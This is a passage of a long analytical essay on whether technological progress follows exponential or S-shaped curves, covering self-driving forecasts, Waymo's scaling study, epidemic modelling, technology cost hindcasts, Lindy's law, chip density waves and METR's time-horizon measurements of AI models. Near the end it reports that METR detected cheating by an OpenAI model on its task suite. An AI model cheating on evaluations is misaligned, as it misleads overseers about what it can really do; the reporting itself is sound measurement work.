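Waymo's distance per disengagement rose from about 5,000 miles in 2016 to 11,000 in 2018 and 30,000 in 2020. An exponential fitted to those years doubles about every year and a half and would reach 500,000 miles in 2026 or 2027. But the figure fell to about 8,000 in 2021, and Waymo had already opened a driverless service in 2020, when the figure was still far below 500,000.

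Such a fall does not necessarily mean that the software got worse. A company that moves its tests from quiet suburbs to a crowded city centre will report more disengagements even if its cars drive better. Companies also had some discretion over which takeovers to report, and a nervous safety driver takes over more often than a relaxed one. Most disengagements would not have ended in a crash. The statistic also leaves out miles driven without a safety driver, which are the most informative.

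Small numbers made the rankings less reliable. In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu ranked ahead of Waymo, with 18,000 miles per disengagement against 13,000, but Baidu had driven less than a tenth as far and its figure was based on six disengagements. The reports were still useful for telling a serious programme from a beginner's, since some companies needed a takeover every few miles, but they were too crude to extrapolate from.

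### A failed trucking company and a change of mind

Stefan Seltz-Axmacher could see progress more clearly than an outsider relying on those reports. His company, Starsky Robotics, ran a truck with nobody aboard on a closed road in 2018 and another on a public highway in 2019, then shut down in 2020. In a farewell post quoted by Image Sensors World (2020), he wrote that the industry was seeing "exponential increases in the cost to improve AI systems", rather than the exponential gains in quality that Moore's law might suggest. He thought that supervised machine learning, in which software learns from examples labelled by people, followed an S-curve. He also observed that the better a model gets, the harder it is to find situations it has not yet learned.

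His evidence was that small teams had nearly caught up with large ones. He thought Comma.ai, a driver-assistance kit maker with 5 to 15 engineers, performed not very differently from Tesla's team of more than 100. Starsky had only 30 engineers when it became one of three companies to run unmanned tests on public roads.

A scaling law predicts that cost grows exponentially with the number of nines of reliability. With b = 0.5, each tenfold cut in error requires 100 times as much data. If the scaling law has no floor, error keeps falling for anyone who can pay for more data, whereas an S-curve levels off for everyone. Small teams would catch up with large ones in either case. Waymo opened its Phoenix service later the same year, which suggests that the industry had faced steep costs rather than a limit on performance.

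Seltz-Axmacher did not blame machine learning alone. He also complained of slow teams, a lack of deployment milestones and "the open secret that there isn't a robotaxi business model", in a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Star self-driving truck firm shuts; AI not safe enough soon enough* (2020). As a founder explaining why his company failed, he had some reason to stress a problem that his rivals shared. But his argument about cost was common at the time, and people applied it to much more than cars. IEEE Spectrum's *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* called the cost of improvement unsustainable for deep learning as a whole, yet AI companies have since spent vastly more and kept improving their models.

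By 2022 Musk was also describing progress that levels off. In an interview with Chris Anderson, the head of TED, he said that self-driving had "so many false dawns", in which a developer seems to have a handle on the problem and then hits a ceiling, according to CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s TED Talk* (2022). He compared progress to a series of log curves, according to Torque News' *An Epic Conversation With Elon Musk, TED2022*. A logarithmic curve rises steeply at first and then more slowly, so in a series of them each approach yields less and less until a new one starts another climb.

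This description is reasonable, and it should have made him cautious about dates, because nobody can date the end of such a series without knowing how many curves are left. In the same interview he said he was confident that Tesla would solve full self-driving in 2022, which he defined as being less likely to have an accident than the average human. According to the summary in Video Highlight's *Elon Musk*, he based this confidence on a new software design and on test cars that could cross Austin with few interventions. Encouraging test drives had also preceded the earlier false dawns. Tesla took the employees out of its Austin taxis nearly four years later.

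### Waymo measures the curve

Until recently, outsiders had to infer the shape of progress from remarks like these. The 2025 study by Baniodeh and colleagues is far more informative because it measured how results changed across 84 models of different sizes trained on the same task.

The data covered 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving, all with a human safety driver at the wheel. A model received five seconds of a traffic scene, including the road layout, the traffic lights and the positions and speeds of road users. It had to predict how eight of those road users would move over the next eleven seconds. The error measure, called cross-entropy loss, is high when a model assigns a low probability to what the road users did.

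Loss fell as a power law in computing when the team enlarged the models and the data together. To find the best mixture, they fixed seven computing budgets and trained models of different sizes within each. The best model size grew in proportion to C^0.63 (±0.08) and the best amount of data in proportion to C^0.44 (±0.06), where C is the computing used in training. With ten times the computing, the best model would therefore be about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. These exponents describe how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. Nobody can use them to work out how much data a safer car needs, because they are not the b in the formula for error.

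The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models trained with the same amount of computing. Their small size suits a car, which has to run its model on board and react quickly, but it also means that driving models need more data for their size. The team suspects that they need the extra data to learn uncommon kinds of driving, which is consistent with the long tail.

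Models with lower loss also drove better in simulation. Waymo's team had the models drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time, and counted a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than a human driver had. Failures fell as training compute increased. This result was useful because several earlier researchers had found that better prediction did not reliably lead to better driving. Those researchers had compared models of different designs, whereas Waymo's team varied only the scale.

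The study has limits that matter for extrapolation. The largest computing budget was at most a few hundred times the smallest, a far narrower range than Kaplan's. Baniodeh and colleagues say this is too narrow a range to establish a power law for driving performance, as opposed to loss. A simulated failure can be just hesitation, so the results don't translate into crashes per mile. The points also already curve, and a power law with a floor fitted them much better than one without.

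The floor may come from traffic itself, since nobody can predict perfectly what a pedestrian will do next. The team thinks it more likely comes from the limited size of their dataset, overlapping examples and the simplified description of the scene that they gave the models, all of which a developer could address. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, who reported a power law in 30,000 hours of driving and large gains from adding more long-tail scenarios. They also cite engineers at Nuro, another self-driving company, whose largest models began to overfit, meaning that they learned the training examples too closely. The engineers warned against scaling past a certain point.

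### Did forecasters really extrapolate a curve?

Critics often say the dates were missed because enthusiasts saw rapid improvement and assumed it would continue. The Slow Ventures essay accused Silicon Valley of extrapolating from "exponential J-curves", but quoted no forecast that did so. Musk's best-documented forecasts rest on a different argument.

In December 2015, Elon Musk promised complete autonomy within about two years. He told Fortune (2015), "I think we have all the pieces", and said the remaining work was to refine them, put them in place and make them work "across a huge number of environments". In his TED talk of 28 April 2017, according to the anonymous collection Muskwiki, he argued that solving vision would solve autonomy. Neither argument depends on a growth rate. Both treat the job as a nearly complete list of components and the long tail of rare situations as finishing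 work, but making a car work in a huge number of environments turned out to be most of the job.

The 2019 argument about Tesla's fleet is closer to extrapolating from a curve, because it holds that more cars produce more data and more data leads to fewer errors. But as CleanTechnica summarizes it, the argument includes no exponent or failure rate, so no one could have calculated a date from it. Seltz-Axmacher's comparison with Moore's law is indirect evidence that others in the industry did expect exponential improvement.

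Exponential extrapolation is a plausible description of the general mood, but there is little documentary evidence that forecasters used it to reach particular dates. The mathematics still shows why the forecasts failed, whether or not the forecasters had a curve in mind. Anyone who expects the last one per cent to take as long as an ordinary one per cent will predict too early a date under almost any assumption about the exponent.

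### Other causes of the delay

Waymo had driverless cars on the road more than five years before Tesla, even though Tesla's cars drove far more miles. At 10,000 miles a year each, 400,000 Teslas cover four billion miles a year, about 700 times as many as Waymo used in its scaling study. Tesla does not collect data from every mile, and Waymo has more data than it used in that study, but the gap is still very large. Waymo used more expensive sensors, including lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and kept to areas it had mapped in detail. Karpathy attributes Waymo's early start to its sensors, although he expects Tesla's cheaper approach to spread further. Good sensors and a limited area make the task easier, which can help more than a great deal of extra data.

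Regulation explains less of the delay, though it can account for delays in particular places. Texas had permissive rules, but no company had a large driverless service there in 2020. Some delays that look regulatory also begin with technical failures, as with Waymo's cars on California's freeways.

Liability probably held carmakers back more than taxi companies. A driver who has to supervise the car is usually liable for a crash, but once nobody has to supervise, the maker or operator becomes the obvious party to sue. This gives a carmaker a reason to keep selling supervised software long after the software has become good. Karpathy lists law and insurance among the issues still to be settled, but nobody has measured how many years of delay they have caused.

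Operating cost mainly affects how fast a working service spreads, which Brooks treats as a separate delay. A taxi company has to buy, clean, charge and repair every car. Karpathy said in 2025 that Waymo had so few cars because they were not economical, though he admitted he had no inside knowledge of the company. Waymo's fleet has since grown to about 4,000, so cost has not stopped it from expanding, but this growth does not show whether the service makes money.

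The Cruise accident in October 2023 removed one of the two leading companies and probably slowed the spread of driverless taxis. But it can't explain why Ford, BMW and Nissan missed their deadlines, which were all in 2021 or earlier.

Some of the dates were also sales talk. According to the Slow Ventures essay, Musk's timelines sold cars and attracted engineers. In 2022, Musk defended aggressive deadlines as a way to drive his teams. A deadline that an executive sets to motivate people is a poor forecast even if the technology improves as he expects. This explanation fits Musk better than Ford or BMW, which had announced planned products and later had to explain why the products did not exist.

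About six years passed between Karpathy's faultless ride and the first public driverless service, and about six more before Waymo reached fifteen cities. Reliability and proof seem to account for most of the first period, because even a company with Google's money and a friendly regulator in Arizona was not ready. Cost, regulation and manufacturing played a larger part in the second.

### Newer models and the sceptics

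Since about 2024, Tesla and its supporters have answered people who expected progress to stall by pointing to the company's end-to-end design. Older systems passed information between separate programs for seeing, predicting and planning, and engineers wrote many of the rules by hand. In an end-to-end system, one neural network learns to turn camera images directly into steering and braking. In *The Bitter Lesson about Self-Driving Cars*, an enthusiast who writes as krim argues that Tesla's software has improved with data and computing since it adopted this design in version 12. He sees this as confirming computer scientist Richard Sutton's thesis that general methods that exploit more computing beat methods built on human knowledge.

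Krim is a partisan source, but the spread of Tesla's unsupervised taxis during 2026 supports part of his case. In scaling-law terms, a new design can start with a lower error, learn faster from each mile or lower the error floor. Waymo's results make the last plausible, because Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that their simplified scene description caused some of the floor, and an end-to-end system does not use one. Assuming that the old systems' plateau was permanent was the same kind of mistake as assuming that their early gains would continue.

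Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of Tesla's progress comes from the new design. Tesla also changed its onboard computers and limited its taxis to chosen areas, and it has not published failure rates for comparing the versions.

Patel put a broader version of the argument to Karpathy, suggesting that much of the lost decade went into basic perception and common sense, such as understanding a person who waves a car down a side road. If modern AI models already have those abilities, entering a new field might be more like taking a working car to a new city. Karpathy was not sure how much the models provide "for free", since they still make many mistakes. He also refused to count self-driving as finished, because to him it means people no longer need a driving licence. By that standard it is still far off, although Waymo and Tesla have expanded faster in the past year than his remarks suggested.

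## Can the early part of a curve show where it will bend?

If Tesla's driverless registrations in Texas kept doubling every five weeks, the state would have more robotaxis within two years than the whole United States has cars. The growth has to slow, but it is hard to predict when from the registrations so far, because the early part of a logistic curve contains almost no information about its ceiling.

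### Why the two curves look alike

In the logistic formula, y = K / (1 + c × 2^(−t/d)), the 1 in the denominator hardly matters while y is far below the ceiling K. Without it, the formula describes an exponential curve, x = (K/c) × 2^(t/d). The two curves are related by

y = x / (1 + x/K)

and a line of algebra gives the gap between them as a share of the exponential:

(x − y) / x = y / K

The percentage by which a logistic curve falls below its matching exponential therefore equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling it is 1% lower, at 10% it is 10% lower, and at the inflection point, which is half the ceiling, it is 50% lower.

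In practice the gap is even harder to see, because the forecaster has to estimate the doubling time from the same data. As a logistic curve climbs from 1% to 10% of its ceiling, it stays within 3% of an exponential whose doubling time is 4% longer than the logistic's initial doubling time. A forecaster whose measurements are off by 5% would need a great many of them to tell the two curves apart.

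The inflection point comes when the exponential, x, equals the ceiling, K. If the exponential is now at x₀ and its doubling time is d, the inflection point is d × log₂(K/x₀) away. A ceiling ten times as high delays it by d × log₂(10), or about 3.3 doubling times. Suppose Tesla's Texas registrations, which stood at about 1,840 in late November, follow a logistic curve with a doubling time of five weeks. The table shows the effect of different ceilings.

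| Assumed ceiling | Gap below the exponential in late November | Inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 cars | 9% | March 2027 |
| 200,000 cars | 0.9% | July 2027 |
| 2,000,000 cars | 0.09% | November 2027 |

Even with the lowest ceiling, the list would be only about 190 cars short of the exponential. Tesla has registered as many as 285 cars in a day, so a gap that small would go unnoticed.

Uncertainty about the ceiling affects a forecast of when growth will slow less than a forecast of how large the total will get. The ceilings in the table differ a hundredfold, but the bend moves by only eight months. A rough estimate of the ceiling is therefore enough to predict roughly when growth will slow, provided the estimate is based on something other than the curve, such as how many people would ride in a robotaxi. Most claims about AI are about whether a curve will pass some threshold, and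 to judge those a forecaster needs to know the ceiling itself.

In *Limits of Predicting Epidemic Outbreaks*, Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem describe fitting a logistic curve to early data as ill-conditioned, meaning that small changes in the data can produce large changes in the result. They simulated an epidemic that followed a logistic curve with small random errors, fitted the curve to its early part, and repeated this 10,000 times to see how widely the estimated inflection points varied. They concluded that a good fit to past data does not imply an accurate forecast, whatever the forecasting method.

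### What happened when people tried it on epidemics

In the spring of 2020, governments wanted to know when COVID-19 cases would peak, and many researchers gave them dates. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) asked in *Predictability* whether anyone could know, and their abstract begins "No, they can't." They moved the answer to the title in the final version, which *PNAS* published that October.

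They used a standard epidemic model, in which susceptible people become infected and then recover or die, and added a lockdown. People enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, because they have essential jobs or because they break the rules. Let R₀ be the number of people whom one infected person would infect at the start. Under lockdown this number falls towards

R₀ × p / (p + q)

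If the result is below 1, cases peak and then decline. If it is above 1, cases go back to growing exponentially, but more slowly, until the virus starts to run out of people to infect. Either way, the curve bends after the lockdown begins, so a bend is not evidence that a peak is coming.

The team fitted this model to Spain's active cases from 1 to 29 March. Schools had closed on 11 March and the general lockdown had begun on 14 March, so the data already included a visible slowdown. The model matched the past well, but only 26% of the parameter values that fitted led to a peak. The rest led to slower growth. The 95% range for the coming weeks ran from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth.

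Spain's cases peaked around 18 April, but the government had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended. Castro and colleagues think the closure may be why cases peaked, so the peak doesn't show that 26% was too low. An intervention like this can bend a curve in a way that no amount of earlier data could reveal. Even three weeks after the peak, the model could only place the end of the outbreak (fewer than 1,000 active cases) within a window of about three months.

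Poor data explained only part of the uncertainty. The team also simulated an outbreak that the lockdown slowed but failed to control, and fitted the model to complete, error-free case data from its growing phase. The projections still varied widely, but only 3% of them showed the outbreak under control. With perfect data, then, the method was mostly right about whether cases would peak but poor at estimating how many there would be. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

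A simulation from the Santa Fe Institute also found that timing varied much less than size. It reduced the spread of a disease by a random amount each day and counted the days until each infected person infected no more than one other. Across a million runs, this usually took about 18 days, and only rarely as few as 13 or as many as 25. Yet the final sizes of the outbreaks could differ by several factors of ten, because a few extra days of exponential growth at the wrong moment add many cases.

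Choosing a logistic curve also settles part of the question, because every logistic curve levels off. A person who fits one to a growing epidemic will always find a peak. Castro and colleagues point out that such curves cannot represent an outbreak that slows without stopping, or the months-long plateau Spain later had. A person who fits an exponential assumes instead that growth will not level off. According to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, models with exponential growth can greatly overestimate an epidemic when they leave out interventions and changes in behaviour. The same review holds that the dire early estimates probably helped bring about the international response, so some of those forecasts may have failed partly because people acted on them.

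Epidemics are a harsh test because cases can double in days and governments intervene to break the trend. Technologies usually change more slowly, and most people involved want the trend to continue.

### What long records of technology show

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas for technological improvement on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. The formulas included a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. The team fitted each formula to the data up to some past year and compared its forecasts with what happened afterwards, a method called hindcasting.

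Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The two laws nearly coincide because production usually grew exponentially. The team dropped a formula by the economist William Nordhaus that combined the two laws because, much like the epidemic models, it fitted the past well but forecast badly.

The errors grew steadily as the forecasts reached further ahead. The team measured them in logarithms, so that a forecast of double the actual value counts as much as a forecast of half, and found that the square root of the error rose in a straight line at about 2.5% a year. Using data up to 2009, for example, they forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error that put the price between 3 and 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range from 0.4 to 11 cents.

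Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, went further and worked out how large the errors ought to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. A shock in this model is permanent, so the forecaster always starts from the latest price and not from an old trend line. If the forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to

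τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from error in estimating the rate of improvement, which matters more the further ahead one forecasts. When the rate is estimated from five yearly changes, the typical error twenty years ahead is about nine times the error one year ahead.

Farmer and Lafond checked this against 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each made from six years of data and reaching up to twenty years ahead. Squared errors were about twice as large as the simple model implied, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. After a correction for this, the model matched the errors at nearly every horizon. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to eleven years ahead, whereas they would have been consistently too optimistic if most exponential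 trends bent within a decade or two. Beyond eleven years, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

This is the best evidence that a steady rate of improvement is a sensible default, but the sample is biased towards technologies that kept improving. The study began with 66 technologies and left out the 13 whose improvement over the whole record was not statistically significant, including nuclear power and crude oil. A forecaster in the past would not have known which ones to leave out. People are also more likely to collect long records of technologies that succeed. Most of the remaining 53 were chemicals, and all the series measured cost, so they are weaker evidence about what a technology can do. Technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily, so extrapolating an unusually fast trend calls for more caution.

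### Two opposite mistakes

Rodney Brooks calls careless extrapolation "exponentialism". In 2017 he described how real exponentials can end, and also objected that no process comparable to the shrinking of components on a chip was driving progress in AI. He saw the success of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, as an isolated event that took thirty years to develop and that nobody had expected. There might be more such events, but no law sets how often they happen.

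This is a good objection to a curve with no known cause, but it doesn't show that the curve will bend soon. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, makes that further claim. Its author reasons that nothing grows exponentially for ever, that AI will run into limits of computing, algorithms, data and experiment, and that any one of these would be enough to stop the growth. The essay then puts the ceiling at roughly the level of a very intelligent person who remembers all human knowledge. A commenter replied that he also expected an S-curve, but one that would level off far above human ability. Both positions are consistent with the premise that limits exist. The essay's case for a low ceiling rests mainly on its claims that more text would add little and that experiments in the physical world are slow. Those are claims about the process behind the curve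 and have to be judged separately.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that the existence of limits doesn't imply an early bend. He accepts that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, but not necessarily "at the exact moment you're doing your analysis". His examples include United Nations projections of falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline about to ease, and a curve fitted to the time horizons of AI models in early 2026, which by his account was wrong as soon as the next model was released.

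His clearest example is solar power. A chart by A. E. Hoekstra compares actual installations with the projections in successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook*, the annual report of the International Energy Agency. The agency repeatedly projected that installations would level off or dip, but they kept growing. The agency can say in its defence that its main scenarios show the effect of existing policies and are not forecasts. But after several projections had proved too low, readers had good reason to doubt the assumption that policy would not change. Price data also gave them reason to doubt the projections. Farmer and Lafond found that solar modules had become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, and their method gave only a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

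Alexander gives the airspeed record as an example of the opposite mistake. The record rose through three or four generations of engine, from propellers to turbojets and ramjets, but has stood at about 3,500 kilometres an hour since 1976. Anyone who extended the earlier rise to the present would be badly wrong, though Alexander names no forecaster who did. Misplaced optimism is documented for nuclear power in the United States, where forecasts of its cost were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, according to research that Farmer and Lafond cite. Those forecasts relied on expert judgment, and a simple extrapolation of past costs, which were rising, would probably have been more accurate.

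Alexander's and Brooks's examples of mistakes cannot show which kind is more common. Hindcasts of dozens of technologies are better evidence, and they suggest that improvement will probably continue over the next several years, with a wide margin of error.

### Does a trend's age predict its future?

Alexander says the best way to forecast a trend is to understand what produces it. For a process that nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's law. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) defines this as the tendency of a technology's remaining life expectancy to be proportional to its current age. A technique that has been used for a century will probably outlast one that appeared last year. This pattern holds if lifespans follow a power-law distribution, with many short lives and a few extremely long ones.

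Alexander dates the current period of AI progress from 2019. That makes it seven years old, so he would expect about seven more, with a 22% chance that it lasts less than two. His figures match a rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed in 1993. If something has lasted P years, its chance of lasting at least another F years is

P / (P + F)

With P = 7 and F = 2, this comes to 78%, so the chance of an earlier end is 22%. Seven years is the median under this rule. Alexander calls it the average, but the average is infinite because the rule gives so much weight to extremely long futures.

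The result depends heavily on when one assumes the trend began. Alexander mentions 2017 as another possible starting date, which would lower the chance of an end within two years to 18%. Someone who thought a new trend began in 2024 would get 50%. Alexander acknowledges that people choose the date somewhat arbitrarily, and that he does not know what the assumed distribution means for AI.

The physicist Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, found a more basic flaw in the usual argument for Gott's rule. If we come across something at a random moment of its existence and don't know its age, there is a 50% chance that it is in the first half of its life. This is true of anything, but it is useless as a forecast. Once we learn the age, the chance that it will last depends on how long things of that kind usually last, and the fact that we arrived at a random moment gives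 us no further information. For example, Gott's rule would give a 90-year-old woman an even chance of reaching 180, which we know is wrong because we know how long people live.

Caves therefore accepts the rule only for phenomena with no identifiable time scale. He tested it on a baseball prediction that Gott made with the rule in 1996. The Chicago White Sox had last won the World Series in 1917, and the rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Assuming that every team had the same chance each year gave 26%. They won in 2005. One win is weak evidence for the second method, but that method used relevant knowledge that Gott's rule left out. In his earlier paper of the same title, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves noted that the rule gave the journal *Nature*, then 123 years old, a 5% chance of surviving for more than another 2,337 years. Gott's 95% range for the journal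 ran from about 3 to 4,800 years, which is so wide that the prediction could hardly fail.

Lindy's law also concerns survival, whereas a growth trend continues only if the quantity keeps growing. A book that has been in print for a century uses up nothing by staying in print for another. But a quantity that doubles every year gets closer to any fixed ceiling with each doubling, so a long run of growth can be a reason to expect it to end sooner. If progress depends on spending that doubles each year, then seven more years of progress require annual spending to reach 128 times its current level.

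Alexander might answer that this is knowledge of the process, and that he recommended Lindy's law only for people who have no such knowledge. That is fair, but it makes the law of little use here. As he says, forecasters know how AI companies build data centres and what they cost. That knowledge includes time scales of the sort Caves had in mind, so the 22% is an illustration, not an estimate. Alexander's demand that sceptics produce a model or accept a default is still reasonable, but it applies equally to anyone who says the curve will reach a particular height.

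### One S-curve after another

Moore's law is the standard example of Kurzweil's claim that successive S-curves can add up to lasting exponential growth. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on genetic data, describes the law as exponential growth made up of successive S-curves.

In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) looked for the separate curves in data on the densest chip that Fairchild or Intel made each year from 1959 to 2013. They counted transistors per square millimetre rather than per chip, because a bigger chip can hold more transistors at the same density. A two-stage exponential, with doubling times of 17 and 33 months, left long runs of data on one side of the line. Two logistic curves fitted better and six fitted best, even after a statistical penalty for the extra parameters. In a typical wave, density rose about tenfold in six years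 and then hardly changed for at least three.

Burg and Ausubel link the waves to particular inventions, including the planar transistor of 1959, the metal-oxide transistor that came to market in 1964, the silicon gate that Intel used in its first microprocessors in 1971, and the deep-ultraviolet lithography that chip makers adopted in the 1990s. The count of six waves is somewhat uncertain, because the algorithm that supplied the starting values looked for fast stretches followed by at least four slow years, which favoured pauses, and because the six-wave fit was only modestly better than the two-wave fit.

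If the waves are real, both mistakes were easy to make. A tenfold rise every six years would multiply density by 100,000 in thirty years, but with a three-year pause after each rise, density would grow only about 2,150-fold. Someone who extrapolated from the middle of a wave would have overestimated density nearly fiftyfold, and someone who saw only a pause might have concluded that the trend had ended.

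A series of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if each new ceiling exceeds the last by about the same factor and each new wave arrives after about the same interval. If the intervals lengthen or the factor gets smaller, growth falls below exponential even though new technologies keep coming. Burg and Ausubel report that the shrinking of transistors has slowed substantially since about 2000, despite important inventions in that period.

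Brooks gave a physical reason that partly explains why chips met these conditions for so long. A transistor only has to distinguish between a charge and no charge, and it can do that with half as many electrons. Engineers could therefore keep halving the number of electrons until quantum effects interfered. Aircraft designers could not do the same, because passengers and bombs cannot be halved in size each year.

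The next technology also has to exist in some form before the old one reaches its limits. Researchers demonstrated deep-ultraviolet lithography in 1982, years before chip makers needed it in their factories. The industry used Moore's law to plan its research, as *The real cost of sequencing* notes, so the trend was partly a target that companies worked to meet.

Continued growth also needs someone to pay for it. The cost of building a chip factory doubled about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law, so it rose about a thousandfold over forty years. Chip makers could afford this because the number of buyers kept growing as chips improved. Aviation also had successive S-curves, and Alexander thinks they ended because nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop an engine faster than the ramjet.

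## Are the abilities of today's AI models growing exponentially?

The abilities of AI models have no natural unit comparable to the number of transistors on a chip. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, therefore rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person. By this measure, the best models have improved roughly exponentially since 2019, and probably faster since 2024. People disagree about how precise the measurements are, whether the growth will soon slow, and how far it carries over to ordinary work.

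### From tasks to a doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a financial testing program run thirty times as fast takes eight hours. A computer scores every answer.

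The team then timed professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The "human time" of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. The researchers had to estimate the time for 21 tasks.

Each AI model, equipped with software tools, attempted every task about eight times. Models nearly always succeed at very short tasks and nearly always fail at very long ones, so the team fitted a falling curve to each model's results:

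p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is then a quarter of its 50% horizon. In practice, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The formula is a logistic curve relating a model's success to the length of the task, and it implies nothing about whether progress over the years follows an S-curve.

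The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line:

log₂ h = a + b × date

The slope b is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in February 2019, and o3 had one of about 110 minutes in April 2025, which is nearly twelve doublings in just over six years. The fitted doubling time was 207 days. The team repeated the calculation 10,000 times with randomly resampled tasks and attempts, and got a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust the slope more than any single horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon together.

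A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, measured by how long they take people, though it is often taken to mean that a model can work alone for two hours. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't necessarily have an even chance on each two-hour task. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

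### The measurements so far

In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). The table below uses those estimates for models released from 2023 to 2025. GPT-2's horizon comes from the original paper, and the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
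|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

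The January figures for the newest models are somewhat too high. METR (2026) explained in March that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

The doubling time depends on the starting year and on the tasks.

| Models released | Original 170 tasks | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, with original estimates for models before 2023 |
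| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

If the doubling time really fell from more than six months to about three, growth has either been faster than exponential or switched to a steeper exponential around 2024. But part of the speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. Switching to the new task suite cut the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 by a fifth, although the models were mostly the same. It lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

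By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) called even its enlarged task suite nearly saturated. When it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

A different problem appeared in June, when METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, R&D World reported. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. That is more than four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR considered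 none of the three estimates robust.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that the abilities AI research depends on are still growing fast and getting harder to measure. Some of these abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

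### The argument that critics misread the curve

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, made the best-known case for taking the trend at face value. In a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, he compared talk of an AI plateau to the early weeks of COVID-19, when many commentators treated a pandemic as a remote possibility even though cases were growing exponentially. He thought critics were wrong to see a model make errors and conclude that AI would never do the job well, or to notice little difference between two successive models in conversation and conclude that progress had stopped.

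The time horizons that METR measures had kept doubling. Schrittwieser also pointed to GDPval, an OpenAI test based on work from 44 occupations, on which the best models were approaching the performance of human experts. He expected models to be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026.

Conversation is a poor test of progress in AI models. A model that can do four-hour programming tasks may answer everyday questions no better than a predecessor limited to one-hour tasks, because the predecessor already answered most of them well. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has even odds of success. This horizon passed eight hours in February 2026 if the central estimate for Opus 4.6 is correct, though the uncertainty interval starts at five hours. A model that succeeds on only half of eight-hour tasks is still far from one that an employer could leave alone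 for a day.
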